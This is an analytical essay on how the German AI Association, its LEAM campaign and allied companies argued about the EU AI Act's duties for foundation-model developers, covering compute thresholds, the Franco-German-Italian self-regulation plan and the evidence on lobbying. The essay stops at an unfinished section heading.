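# LEAM, the German AI Association and the EU AI Act's Rules on Foundation Models

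## The two organisations and the law they wanted to change

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and the EU's institutions negotiated the final text for much of 2023. Talks stalled over foundation models, which the final law calls "general-purpose AI models". These are large models that a company trains on broad data and that it, or anyone it supplies, can adapt to many tasks. OpenAI's GPT-4, which ran inside ChatGPT, is an example. Lawmakers could place duties on the companies that train such models, or only on those that put them to risky uses. The German AI Association, a trade body in Berlin, warned that strict duties on developers would hurt the few European companies that build such models. The association had a particular stake in the matter because it had run LEAM (Large European AI Models), a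 campaign for European computing capacity and openly available large models, since 2021.

### The association and its members

The association is called KI Bundesverband in German. It had 393 members on 30 August 2023, according to its entry in the German parliament's register of lobbyists (Deutscher Bundestag, *Detailansicht des Registereintrags*, 2023). In a press release that January, it gave the figure as more than 400 companies (KI Bundesverband, 2023). Jörg Bienert was president at the time and Daniel Abbou was managing director. The first aim listed in the register is legal certainty that favours innovation, in regulation and in data, tax and civil law. Others include research funding, start-up finance and a use of AI that serves people.

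The German AI Association's web page *Germany's largest AI network* describes its members as small and medium-sized companies, start-ups and experts who develop and apply AI. In 2023 the association did not admit large companies. It first did so in 2026, according to KI Bundesverband's *Nach Satzungsreform* (2026), and the engine maker Deutz and the coffee retailer Tchibo were among those that joined. By then the association had grown to 635 members, 66 of them individuals, according to Deutscher Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026).

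Very few of these members were probably training their own foundation models in 2023. In January of that year the association published *Große KI-Modelle für Deutschland* ("Large AI Models for Germany"), a feasibility study for LEAM. The study compared 125 foundation models from around the world, and the only German one was Luminous, by the Heidelberg company Aleph Alpha. A survey for the study went to 373 members of the association and 25 contacts of the AI company Merantix Momentum. Of the 71 companies that replied, 90% had fewer than 100 staff, and about two thirds used foundation models or meant to. Among those that dealt with such models, only 27% were tuning them, which means training an existing model further for a special purpose.

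These figures are uncertain because the response rate was only 18%, and companies with an interest in large models were probably more likely to reply. Still, they suggest that most members were downstream companies, which build someone else's model into their own products or use it in their work. Their interests may differ from those of model developers. If the law exempts developers and regulates only how models are used, downstream companies have to meet all the obligations.

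### LEAM and its feasibility study

Bienert initiated LEAM, which officially launched in June 2021 at the European AI Forum in Brussels. The European AI Forum is also the name of a non-profit that represents AI companies across Europe, and the Bundestag's register lists the German AI Association as a member. That October, during exploratory coalition talks between German parties, the association brought researchers and companies together in Berlin and called on the next government to act fast. The central demand, set out in KI Bundesverband's *Deutsches KI-Ökosystem fordert die zukünftige Bundesregierung zu schnellem Handeln auf* (2021), was public support for an energy-efficient computing centre that science, industry and start-ups could share. The listed participants and supporters include Jonas Andrulis, the founder of Aleph Alpha, and people from the research institutes Fraunhofer and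 DFKI and the retailer REWE.

OECD's *LEAM* (2025) lists the programme's six steps: collect training data, support research, provide very large computing infrastructure, organise continuous model development, bring the models into European business, and develop benchmarks for ethical requirements and European values. The models were to be open source, free for any company to use, and fluent in all European languages. These steps are industrial policy, and none concerns what the law should require of a model developer.

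The German economy ministry then commissioned the association to find out whether the plan could work. The association led the project, with partners including Fraunhofer, DFKI, the internet industry association eco, two law firms and several AI companies. They were to design a dedicated computing centre in Germany for training foundation models and supplying them to business. They took the term "foundation model" from researchers at Stanford University, who had coined it in August 2021. They explained that a developer first trains a large neural network on huge amounts of general data, and what the network learns can then be used in many applications with little or no further training.

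Of the 125 models in the comparison, all from 2017 or later, 73% came from the United States and 15% from China. KI Bundesverband's press release rounded the American share up to about 75%. Companies built 86% of the models and academic institutions 13%. Because this count gives a minor copy the same weight as GPT-3, the authors also sorted the models by novelty, and Europe did worse on that measure. Every breakthrough model came from the US or China, while most models from other countries copied the GPT design with small changes.

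The KI Bundesverband study attributes the lag to shortages of data, skilled staff and computing capacity, with computing capacity the main constraint. Germany's scientific supercomputers could train a GPT-type model with good planning, but they were not available continuously enough for the constant trial and error needed to develop new kinds of model. The study proposed a machine on the scale of Selene, a supercomputer owned by the chip maker Nvidia, which could train a model the size of GPT-3 in a week to a week and a half. It estimated that the hardware would cost about €260 million and the whole centre about €380 million over four years. If the centre were publicly funded, at least 80% of the models would have to be open source.

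Survey answers from companies that did not yet use foundation models fit this diagnosis. About 58% of them wanted lower costs, and the same share wanted open-source models or better access to data. Fewer cited a lack of computing infrastructure (38%), data protection law (33%), or a lack of qualified staff or European models (25% each). Data protection law was the only legal obstacle among these. The large German companies that the authors interviewed also worried about data protection. They wanted to adapt existing foundation models rather than build their own, but the American models were often available only through an online interface, so a company would have had to send sensitive data out of Europe.

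The AI Act plays little part in the chapters where readers would expect it. The "legal framework" chapter covers EU state aid law, public procurement law and public-sector pay rules, because it deals with who could lawfully pay for the computer and its staff. The Act does come up in an interview with Feiyu Xu, then head of AI at the software company SAP, who said that in areas such as recruitment, companies can only use AI models that conform to rules like the AI Act. In his foreword, Bienert promised attention to "coming standards and regulations" but did not name any.

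Parts of the chapter on trustworthy models are closer to the case for regulation than to the case against it. The chapter covers fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, security and data protection. The section on transparency describes how someone could steer a chatbot to tell its users only one side of a matter. It concludes that control over foundation models is still weak and that more research, and then probably regulation too, will be necessary. The section on reliability warns that nobody can predict a large model's abilities in advance, which makes its potential for misuse hard to judge.

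The study's position on dividing responsibility between the developer and the downstream company partly supports each side of the later dispute. It says that how people interact with a system depends mostly on the finished application and cannot be determined by the foundation model alone. But some faults may have to be fixed in the model itself, so the study calls for governance rules that cover the developer as well as the application provider. It would be a stretch to read this as support for the duties that the European Parliament later wrote. The study came out five months before the Parliament adopted them, and it was written with a publicly backed project in mind, where a duty to document and test costs a private competitor nothing.

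The German AI Association issued the 2023 statements on foundation models and the AI Act discussed below in its own name. LEAM is not known to have issued a statement on the Act in its own name, and the association also published the campaign's basic documents, from the first position paper to the feasibility study. The European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023), also discussed below, is a joint statement with Aleph Alpha and two smaller AI companies, Lengoo and Nyonic. LEAM did not sign it. LEAM is connected to the lobbying through Bienert, who initiated the campaign and led the association, and through the shared aim that Europeans should train large models themselves. Backing the call for a supercomputer did not commit a research institute to a view on the AI Act.

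### How the drafts treated foundation models

The Commission proposed to regulate AI according to its use. It wanted to ban a few practices, attach heavy duties to a list of high-risk uses such as screening job applicants, and leave most other software with light duties or none. This works well for a product with a single purpose, but the same foundation model can write hotel descriptions for one customer and rank job applicants for another. The Commission's text of April 2021, written before most people had heard of such models, contained no rules for them, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing's history of the drafts.

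The Council, which represents the governments of the member states, changed its position more than once. Its presidency, which drafts the text, passes to another country every six months. In 2021, Slovenia added an article that left general-purpose AI as such outside the law and imposed duties only when someone supplied or used it for a specific application that the Act covered. France then proposed certain duties for general-purpose AI that might be used as a high-risk system or as part of one. The Czech presidency went further and, according to Taylor Wessing, wanted such AI to meet all the duties of a high-risk system. The Council adopted its common position in December 2022, under the Czech presidency. That position placed duties on the developers of general-purpose AI, but still only if the AI might be put to a high-risk use.

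The Parliament broke that link. Two of its committees agreed a text in May 2023 and the full house adopted its position in June. It defined a foundation model by its broad training data, the generality of its output and its adaptability to a wide range of tasks, and in a new Article 28b it gave every developer of one a set of duties, whatever the eventual use. Inside Privacy, a blog of the law firm Covington, goes through them. The developer would have to

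- show, through design, testing and analysis, that it had identified and reduced foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law;
- check its data sources for suitability and bias;
- reach appropriate levels of performance, predictability, safety and cybersecurity;
- meet sustainability standards;
- write extensive technical documentation and usable instructions for downstream companies;
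- register the model in an EU database before release.

Developers of generative AI models, which produce text, images, audio or video, would also have to publish a summary of the copyrighted material in their training data.

With three positions on the table, the trilogue could begin. This is the closed negotiation in which Parliament, Council and Commission settle the final text of a law. Spain held the Council presidency in the second half of 2023, and before the fourth round, on 24 October, it circulated a compromise with three tiers. The European AI Forum summarised the plan in order to object to it:

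1. All foundation models would carry transparency duties. Developers would document the model and its training, evaluate it on benchmarks, and report the results of internal red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model fail or cause harm.
2. "Very capable" models would carry additional duties, including red-teaming by vetted outsiders. The dividing line would be the computing power used in training, in floating point operations, the elementary calculations a computer performs. (The Forum's text has "per second" here, which would measure the speed of a machine; a training threshold counts the total.)
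3. Certain widely used general-purpose systems would form a group of their own, with the number of registered business or private users as the test.

| Text | What triggers duties | What a model developer would owe |
|---|---|---|
| Commission, April 2021 | A risky use | Nothing for the model as such |
| Council, December 2022 | A possible high-risk use | Duties modelled on those for high-risk systems |
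| Parliament, June 2023 | Being a foundation model | The full list in Article 28b |
| Spanish presidency, October 2023 | Being a foundation model, then computing power or number of users | Documentation and internal tests for all; outside testing for the most capable |

After the October round an agreement along these lines looked likely. The Parliament had given up its demand for one uniform set of duties, and in Taylor Wessing's reading the stricter tier would have applied mainly to the leading developers, most of them outside Europe. On 5 November the presidency produced a draft that required all developers of foundation models to supply technical documentation and proof that they respected copyright. Those with the most powerful models would also have to register them, undergo audits and assess systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm that such models could cause across the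 EU. Which tier a company like Aleph Alpha would fall into depended on a threshold that nobody had yet set. The Council wanted the Commission to set the criteria within 18 months of the law's entry into force, while the Parliament wanted them in the Act itself. They were still arguing about this on 9 November, when Germany, France and Italy opposed any binding rules for foundation models.

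## The association's case against strict duties for model developers

When the three governments objected in November 2023, the German AI Association had already spent five months arguing against Article 28b, the Parliament's list of duties for every developer of a foundation model. On 14 June, the day the Parliament voted, the association issued a press release accusing the Parliament of an unfounded and disproportionate fear of a new technology (KI Bundesverband, 2023). In July, it published a longer position paper for the trilogue, *Towards the finish line* (2023).

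Between the two, on 30 June, Bienert and Abbou signed the *Open letter to the representatives of the European Commission* with more than 150 executives. Other signatories include the heads of Siemens, Renault and Deutsche Telekom, the three founders of the French model developer Mistral AI, and Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at the American company Meta. Jonas Andrulis of Aleph Alpha is not on the list.

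The October statement on the Spanish plan came from the European AI Forum and three AI companies. The association did not sign it but was close to those who did. KI Bundesverband's web page *European AI Forum* describes the association as the Forum's initiator, and the European AI Forum's *EAIF welcomes Landmark Agreement on AI Act* (2023), a press statement of 10 December, names Abbou as the Forum's president. The October text is therefore reasonable evidence of what the association could accept, though weaker than the July paper. The German AI Association (2023) published its own statement on the trilogue on 30 November.

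### Who can know what a model will do

Most of the case depends on the claim that a model becomes risky only through how it is used. For example, a gap in the training data about women's careers matters a great deal in software that screens job applicants but hardly at all in software that summarises machine manuals. The Commission had based its proposal on this idea. In the July paper, the German AI Association complained that the Parliament had abandoned the idea by placing duties on the model itself, and asked that a model without an intended purpose never count as high-risk. Detlef Eckert, a consultant who contributed to the paper, added that generative AI would soon be part of almost every application, so rules for the models would in effect regulate all AI.

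The association wanted the law to acknowledge that developers have only limited control over what others do with their models. In a contribution to the same paper, Andrulis called Article 28b an "inappropriate upstream shift of responsibility". He said a developer could not fulfil three of its duties without knowing the intended use: reducing risks, assessing bias in data sources and preventing unlawful content. He considered other duties vague or irrelevant to a developer's work. He argued that environmental impact depends on the infrastructure of whoever runs the model, and that global copyright law is so complex that compliance is "virtually impossible".

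The objection about bias is strong, because nobody can say whether a dataset is balanced enough without knowing what it will be used for. The objection about unlawful content is weaker. If a model will explain to anyone how to build a bomb, the developer can discover this before it has any customers, and is better placed to correct it than a company that rents the model through an online interface. On energy, Andrulis was right about running a model but not about training it, since the developer decides how and where to train. The association had itself conceded in its January feasibility study that some faults may have to be fixed in the model itself.

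The July paper also includes the view of a downstream company, super.AI, whose software extracts information from documents such as invoices. Sina Youn of super.AI explained that the company used GPT-4 and so depended heavily on OpenAI, but could never be sure that OpenAI would do what the Act required, or do it in time. She asked whether super.AI would have to stop using the model if it suspected a breach, and who would be liable. Youn meant this as a warning against the Act. But if developers had no duties at all, super.AI would be just as dependent on OpenAI and would have less right to information from it. Her questions are better read as a request for clear rules on liability. The association also wanted such rules for open-source models, so that whoever gives a model away for free would not be liable for what others sell with it.

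### Costs, small companies and the American lead

In the June press release, Abbou objected mainly to the financial burden. He warned that dangerously high compliance costs and considerable liability risks would acutely endanger the emergence of European foundation models and give large American technology companies a further advantage. Much of the cost of compliance is fixed. A developer has to document and test a model however many customers it has, so a newcomer with few customers faces a higher cost per customer. Shin (2023), in *Over 150 top execs fear Europe will create a ‘critical productivity gap’*, quotes the Hamburg law professor Georg Ringe making a similar point. He said that companies like Google have "an armada of lawyers", while start-ups may think twice about doing anything, or about doing it in Europe.

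In his foreword to the July paper, Bienert argued that the rules would arrive after American and Chinese companies had consolidated their lead. He said those companies would cope with any regulation and even ask for more, because regulation creates barriers to entry and "a defensible moat" against rivals.

It is hard to dispute that large companies can absorb the rules more easily, but less certain that they would ask for them. Krempl and Hahn, in *Business Leaders Sound the Alarm*, recount a *TIME* investigation which found that OpenAI had successfully lobbied to weaken key parts of the Act. LeCun's signature on the open letter also suggests that large companies may not want strict rules. The size of their advantage also depends on whether all developers have the same duties. Under Article 28b they did, but the Spanish tiers would have placed the heavier duties mainly on the leading developers,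 which greatly weakens the argument that the rules would protect those developers from competition.

The signatories of the open letter predicted that innovative companies could move abroad and that investors could withdraw from European foundation models. The German version, the *Offener Brief an die Vertreter der Europäischen Kommission*, calls this highly likely. The prediction about investors is plausible, since they can invest in companies that sell elsewhere. Moving abroad would help a developer less than the letter implies, because the Act applies to anyone who supplies a model in the EU, wherever the company is based.

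Dragoș Tudorache, one of the Parliament's negotiators, replied that the draft set up a "light regulatory regime" that required only transparency. This was also inaccurate, since Article 28b went well beyond transparency.

None of the four texts contains an estimate of what these duties would have cost. The closest thing to one is in the July paper, where Tina Klüwer of the Berlin start-up centre K.I.E.Z. reported that German AI start-ups were on average three years old and had three employees. Such companies would certainly struggle with paperwork, but a team of three does not normally train a foundation model, so her figures are more relevant to the Act's other rules than to Article 28b.

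The association could fairly answer that lawmakers should have supplied the numbers. The Commission's 2021 impact assessment did not cover the rules that the Council and the Parliament added later, so the association concluded that developers faced "unpredictable compliance costs". This is perhaps its strongest argument, since it holds whether the true costs were high or low. However, it supports a new assessment before the vote and does not necessarily justify lighter duties.

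The Council had proposed exempting very small suppliers of high-risk systems from the requirement to have a quality management system. The association thought this would be useless in practice, because start-ups intend to grow and would soon exceed the size limit. It preferred a public investment plan to accompany the Act, with funds to help small companies comply, as well as training, templates and examples of good practice.

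### What the association would accept

In the July paper, the association wrote that foundation models could have a massive impact on the economy and society and "need to be handled carefully". It did not ask for a law that exempted developers from all duties. Each of the four texts contains at least one counter-proposal, and these proposals became more detailed over the summer.

| Text | In whose name | What it would require |
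|---|---|---|
| Press release, 14 June (KI Bundesverband) | The association | Labels on content made by generative AI |
| Open letter, 30 June | Executives, including Bienert and Abbou | Duty of care in development, labels on AI-generated content, safety tests before release |
| Position paper, July (German AI Association) | The association | Reasonable transparency and data governance; bench tests under a certification authority; documents for authorities on demand; disclaimers; documented cybersecurity tests to EU standards |
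| Statement, 24 October (European AI Forum) | The Forum, Aleph Alpha, Lengoo and Nyonic | For all models: detailed documentation and internal red-teaming. For closed models also: outside red-teaming, a system to assess and reduce risks, independent audits |

The open letter's signatories wanted the law to state broad principles and an expert body at EU level to put them into practice, adapting them in dialogue with business as the technology changed. They also called for a legally binding framework with the United States. Krempl and Hahn summarised the letter as a call for self-regulation, but neither language version contains one. The two versions differ on safety tests. In the English version, duty of care, labelling and testing before release "must be enforced", whereas the German version lists transparency instead of duty of care, and all three are aspects that must of course be *geprüft*,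 which can mean no more than "examined".

The July list is more concrete, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that risk lies only in the use. In the summary of the paper, the association says that requirements should be proportionate to the risk of the specific use case. Yet its list for developers applies before anyone has chosen a use. A certification authority would design and supervise standard tests of how a model behaves on critical issues, which amounts to an official check of the model itself. The association left out a general duty to find and reduce risks to health, democracy or fundamental rights, as well as registration, an energy standard and a summary of copyrighted training data. Companies that build on the models commercially would have high-risk duties only for deliberately high-risk uses.

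By October the Forum and the three companies were proposing considerably more duties. Every developer would document its data, its training methods, the people who helped adapt the model through feedback, the known risks and the results of any evaluations. It would also write a technical paper with enough detail, including code and training settings, for others to replicate the training. Developers who published the model, the documents on its risks and a guide to responsible use would have no further obligations. All other developers would need red-teaming by outside testers vetted by the EU's planned AI Office, and a system for assessing and reducing risks, including "possible systemic risks". After release, independent auditors would check compliance regularly.

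In July Andrulis had called a duty to reduce risks unworkable, but in October Aleph Alpha accepted one for closed models. Closed models were treated differently because outsiders cannot examine them as they can open ones, and have to trust the developer. That is a sensible reason to ask closed developers for more information, but openness is a poor guide to danger, because it does not make a model less capable and nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. A start-up with one small closed model would have to pay for outside testers and auditors, while a large company that published a far more capable model would not. The condition for openness was also loose, since developers could publish "subject to" intellectual property rights and business secrets.

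### The dispute over compute thresholds

The Forum and its partners said they did not oppose a tiered approach, but they objected to the Spanish presidency's use of training computation to separate the tiers. They argued that the amount of computation is unrelated to a model's risk and does not correlate with its capabilities, that lawmakers would have to update the threshold constantly, and that developers could easily get around it.

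They also wrongly wrote that training FLOPs generally relate to CPU usage and not GPU usage. Any chip can perform these operations, but developers train large models overwhelmingly on GPUs, which perform many calculations in parallel, or on similar specialized chips. The CPU, a computer's general-purpose processor, does little of this work. The European Commission (2025) offers GPU use as one of two ways to estimate training compute in its guidelines on general-purpose models. A developer multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their top speed and the share of that speed they reached.

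The other method needs only the size of the model and of its training data:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the training compute, P the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and D the number of tokens (the words and word fragments it learns from). As Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, explain, the model needs about two operations per parameter to process a token, and about four more to work out how its parameters should change. Take a model with 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens:

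6 × (70 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12) = 8.4 × 10^23 FLOPs

Training the model would take about a twelfth of the 10^25 operations that the EU later set as the threshold for systemic risk. That is still more than the 10^23 operations that the European Commission uses to recognise a general-purpose model, so the developer would normally have the basic duties but not those for systemic risk.

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100, a common training chip of the time, performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed. At half speed, which is realistic, a thousand of them would need about nine weeks to train the model in the example. Heim and Koessler estimate that the chips for a run of 10^25 operations cost about $7 million, excluding staff and earlier experiments. A threshold at this level therefore leaves out most small developers, as the association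 wanted. In fairness to the Forum, nobody had set the threshold yet in October 2023, and a much lower one would have covered many more companies.

The claim that compute and capability do not correlate is wrong as a general statement. Erben and colleagues reproduce data on 231 language models showing that models trained with more compute are clearly better at predicting text. Models that predict text better also tend to be more capable. Capability and risk are less closely linked, because risk also depends heavily on who uses a model and how well society can defend itself. Heim and Koessler accept this and call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk.

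They defend the compute threshold as a first filter for deciding which models a regulator should examine more closely. Compute is cheap to measure, outsiders can verify it, and a developer can estimate it before training begins. The number of users is unknown before release, and thorough capability tests are expensive and require a finished model. They therefore argue that compute should trigger evaluations, and that the results should determine which safeguards a model needs. The Spanish plan similarly used its threshold to select models for outside red-teaming. A company whose harmless model exceeded the threshold would still have to pay for the tests, but it could then show that the model was harmless.

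The Forum was right about the need for updates. The Commission's guidelines mention small models trained on 36 trillion tokens. With that much data, the 70-billion-parameter model in the example would reach 1.5 × 10^25 FLOPs and cross the threshold without being any larger. Erben and colleagues advised raising the threshold to 10^26 and reviewing it twice a year. By July 2025, France and Germany were pushing for a higher threshold (Bertuzzi 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*). Nine months later, the Commission had still not committed to a change, although tens of models were about to pass the existing threshold (Bertuzzi 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). The threshold was still 10^25 in September 2026.

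The worry about evasion has also become more credible. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists several ways to get frontier abilities from a model below the threshold, such as reusing parts of existing models or spending more computation when the model answers a question, which the Act does not count. Heim and Koessler argue that a developer who only cuts training compute, without changing methods, gets a weaker model. Their argument addresses the simplest form of evasion but not the methods *Beyond Training* lists. The Act addresses evasion by letting the Commission classify a model as a systemic risk even if it falls below the threshold.

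## The German, French and Italian plan, and how far the association backed it

On 18 November 2023, nine days after objecting in the Council, Germany, France and Italy circulated a non-paper, an informal document setting out a negotiating position. They proposed "mandatory self-regulation" for developers of foundation models. The German AI Association responded twelve days later. It agreed that the Act should regulate uses rather than models, but it also asked for a fixed list of requirements for developers, which the governments had not offered.

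### From model cards to possible penalties

Italy, France and Germany's *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* welcomes the Commission's original proposal and argues, as the association had since the summer, that the risks lie in the application of AI and not in the technology. The three governments therefore wanted to separate models such as GPT-4 from general-purpose AI systems, the finished products such as ChatGPT that run on them. Under their plan, the Act would regulate systems. For models, the governments opposed "un-tested norms" and preferred codes of conduct. These could follow both the principles that the G7 countries had agreed that autumn and Article 69 of the draft Act, which encouraged voluntary codes for AI that was not high-risk.

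Germany, France and Italy also rejected a two-tier approach, without giving a reason. According to the summary by the lawyers Kohn and van Neerven (2023) in *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?*, they objected that it would be a "regulation within regulation" that would harm innovation and depart from the risk-based approach. Without tiers, OpenAI would have had the same duties as a start-up with a single small model. Start-ups could accept this only because the duties were so light.

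The compulsory part of the plan was a model card for every foundation model, describing what the model does, its limits and how its developer tested it. The governments' examples of its contents, drawn from industry practice, were the number of parameters, the intended use and limitations, the results of studies on bias, and red-teaming for security. A card only had to address "some level of transparency and security", and developers' own best practice would determine the rest of its contents. The plan set no minimum for testing, so a developer who had never studied bias could perhaps have left that part out.

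Under the plan, an AI governance body "could" help write guidelines and "could" check the model cards. Companies would have an easy way to report a developer who broke the code, and the authority would publish suspected violations. At first, bad publicity would have been the only sanction. This might have deterred a developer that sells to banks and ministries, but it would probably have had less effect on one whose customers had no alternative supplier.

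The governments wanted no penalties at first, and proposed an observation period of unspecified length. If developers repeatedly broke the transparency requirements during that period and left reported breaches uncorrected, the EU could set up a system of sanctions after an analysis and an impact assessment. Setting up that system would probably have required new legislation and taken years. Only transparency breaches could lead to sanctions, although the codes were also supposed to protect models against abuse.

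Such caution is defensible, because the Commission had never assessed what duties for model developers would cost, as the association had complained in July, and the governments' plan would at least have put an assessment before any fines. But the plan also conflicted with its own premise. If risk lies only in the application, it is hard to see why every model, whatever its use, should need a card with security tests.

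### How the talks stalled

The three governments had first raised their objections on 9 November in the Telecommunications Working Party, a technical committee of the Council. The next day the Parliament's negotiators walked out of a meeting on foundation models because the Spanish presidency no longer had a clear mandate, according to Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023). The presidency negotiates for the member states and can offer only what enough of them will support. A Council majority needs states with 65% of the EU's population, and Germany, France and Italy have almost half of it. Blocking a law takes at least four states, so the three needed one more.

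Kai Zenner, an adviser to the German MEP Axel Voss, was among those who walked out. In IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure*, he says that on that day he would have put the chance of success at "maybe 0% or 10%". Time was also short. The last trilogue was due on 6 December, and Kohn and van Neerven put the deadline for a deal at around February 2024 because of the European elections in June.

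The non-paper hardened the dispute. A Parliament official told Euractiv (2023) that it was "a declaration of war". Three days before it appeared, Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's two lead negotiators, had mentioned a possible way out, though he said it was not what he wanted. Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* reports his suggestion that lawmakers could leave foundation models out of the text and hand them to a future AI council and to implementing acts, the detailed rules that the Commission adopts after a law has passed.

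The Commission offered a compromise on 19 November. It replaced "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model" and required model cards from every developer. Models with systemic risk, which the Commission would at first identify by computing power, would carry additional duties. Non-binding codes of practice would help developers comply, and the text did not mention penalties. The model cards and codes were close to what the three governments wanted, but they had rejected a tiered approach. Kohn and van Neerven report that negotiators from all three institutions discussed the text on 21 November and that it became the new basis for the talks.

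### Where the association agreed with the governments

When the German AI Association published its statement on 30 November, it could respond to the Parliament's position, the governments' plan and the Commission's compromise. It agreed with the three governments that the Act should stay technology-neutral, risk-based, and limited to product safety and market regulation. It repeated its objection to classifying models by training compute, and warned that high costs or forced disclosure of trade secrets would put European developers at a disadvantage.

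However, the association did not endorse self-regulation. It put the phrase "mandatory self-regulation" in quotation marks, did not recommend codes of conduct and took no position on penalties. It supported "the spirit" of the Commission's compromise, to the extent that developers would have obligations towards the companies that build on their models. It wanted "a clearly specified and defined list of minimum requirements" for a clearly defined set of developers, which is closer to regulation than anything in the non-paper.

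| | Parliament, June 2023 | Three governments, 18 November | Association, 30 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties for developers | Binding, with the full list in Article 28b | A model card for each model, under a code of conduct | A defined list of minimum requirements |
| Tiers | None in June; accepted in October | Opposed | Critical, because the criteria were unclear |
| Information for downstream companies | Technical documentation and instructions | Whatever the model card contains | Enough documentation to comply with the law and manage liability |
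| Copyright | Public summary of protected training data | Not mentioned | Only proof of compliance with existing law |
| Penalties | Fines | None at first | Not mentioned |

The association did not write out the list in the proposal, although it had proposed one in July. It also did not say which developers the "defined set" would include. If it meant to leave out small developers, it was itself asking for a kind of tier.

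### A conflict of interest among the members

The association wanted a list because many of its members do not build models. It noted that downstream companies were the majority and were often small or medium-sized, with few resources for compliance. For example, a start-up might sell software that screens job applicants using another company's model. Screening is a high-risk use under the Act, so the start-up has to manage the risk of discrimination, but only the model's developer knows what data it was trained on. Without documentation, the start-up would have to test the model as best it could, and might still be liable for faults it had no way of finding.

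For a developer, documentation costs money, and the details that customers need may also help rivals. In a written submission to the Bundestag, Andrulis objected to the cost of several parts of Article 28b, including the duty to provide extensive technical documentation and understandable instructions, which the start-up in the example needs. His company, Aleph Alpha, belonged to the association, according to its August 2023 entry in the Bundestag's lobby register. The gap had narrowed by October, when Aleph Alpha and the European AI Forum offered detailed documentation for all models. The remaining dispute was over how far the law should prescribe it.

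The downstream companies have the better argument on cost. A developer can document a model once for all its customers. Without that documentation, a hundred customers would each have to run their own tests, and would still learn less. Andrulis was right that the developer cannot foresee every use, but it can describe its data and test results without doing so.

The association also argued that if customers bore a legal risk they could not measure, they would prefer developers rich enough to promise to cover their legal costs. European developers would lose customers, and the largest companies would become even stronger. In June the association had warned that strict rules would help American technology companies, and it was now warning that too few rules might also help them. Both warnings can be true, because a small developer could be ruined by a long list of duties but still gain from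 a short one that makes customers trust it.

Some downstream companies sided with the developers. According to Eulerpool's *Critical Two Weeks*, an unsigned article, SAP and Siemens wrote to the Chancellery and two ministries with the business forum of the Social Democratic Party to warn of overregulation. SAP was building an assistant that used Microsoft technology to write job descriptions, and wanted access to models from several suppliers. Neither company would have qualified to join the association at the time. Both could probably negotiate documentation into their contracts, which a small start-up cannot do.

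### How much lobbying explains

Campaigners against corporate lobbying believe that the companies were behind the governments' plan. In November 2023, Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* reported that senior Commission officials had held 97 meetings on AI that year, 84 of them with companies and trade associations, 12 with civil society and one with academics. Industry's share was somewhat smaller over the whole year, at 93 of 120 meetings, with 21 going to civil society (Katzemich, Eschmann and Eberhardt, 2024, in *EU-Lobbyreport 2024*). These meetings concerned AI in general, so they are weak evidence of who persuaded the German or French government.

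In a March 2024 press release with the German group LobbyControl and the French Observatoire des Multinationales, Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) counted 12 high-level meetings between Aleph Alpha and the German government from June to November 2023. Chancellor Olaf Scholz, economy minister Robert Habeck and digital minister Volker Wissing took part in such meetings. According to an accompanying article by Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), Andrulis also met the whole cabinet at its August retreat in Meseberg. LobbyControl obtained papers in which Aleph Alpha insisted that the law should regulate only the application of AI models. Felix Duffy of LobbyControl concluded that this access "led to a watering down of the rules".

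The meetings show that Aleph Alpha had exceptional access for a start-up, and the papers show what it asked for, but they do not establish that the government changed its mind because of them. It is unclear how many of the 12 meetings dealt with the AI Act. Katzemich and colleagues point out that German ministries do not publish their lobby meetings, so there is nothing to compare the figure with. The argument that only applications are risky was also not Aleph Alpha's alone, since the Commission had built its 2021 proposal on it and Microsoft and OpenAI were making it too.

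In France the link is easier to see. The French presidency of the Council proposed duties for general-purpose AI in 2022, before the start-up Mistral AI existed. Cédric O, a former state secretary for digital affairs and Mistral's adviser and co-founder, also called for more regulation that year, but in 2023 he helped start the open letter against the Parliament's text. Representatives of Mistral and another French start-up, Dust, dined with President Macron at the Élysée. Dust's founder, Stanislas Polu, wrote afterwards that he had said something one week and seen the head of state make an announcement based on it the next. His account is unusually direct testimony, though he had reason to be flattered.

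The three governments' non-paper suited Google better than Microsoft. *Byte by byte* quotes a Microsoft paper of 13 October that favoured rules for only the most capable models, which amounts to a tier. A few days later, Google wanted the negotiators to reject the tier for advanced models. Corporate Europe Observatory also reports a suspicion that Mistral did the "dirty work" for Microsoft, which announced a €15 million investment in the company in February 2024. Green MEPs asked the Commission to look into it, but the timing of the deal alone is weak evidence for the suspicion.

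None of this is evidence about the association. Corporate Europe Observatory's March article does not mention the association, and according to its register entry, Aleph Alpha did its own lobbying, with five named employees. The association's statement of 30 November came after the non-paper and contradicted it on the point that mattered most to downstream companies.

The association did have its own access to the economy ministry, though. On 20 April 2023 the ministry held an online roundtable on large AI models with company executives. The programme in the officials' briefing, BMWK's *KI-Roundtable zu großen KI-Modellen* (2023), lists the association as giving the opening talk. The subject was competitiveness, and the briefing mentions the AI Act only in passing. But the officials took their figures on the American lead from the LEAM feasibility study, and warned that Germany might become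 dependent on American models. So the association had helped give the ministry an industrial motive for protecting German developers before the first of Aleph Alpha's 12 meetings, though it had not asked for self-regulation.

Lobbying by Mistral and Aleph Alpha probably did much to turn a general wish for European champions into a specific position on the AI Act. The claim that the two companies "tipped the scales" goes further than the evidence, particularly for Germany. The companies argued that strict rules would set them back against American and Chinese competitors. In a press release that predates the watchdogs' March findings, Aleph Alpha (2023) said its approach had always been moderate.

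### The December agreement

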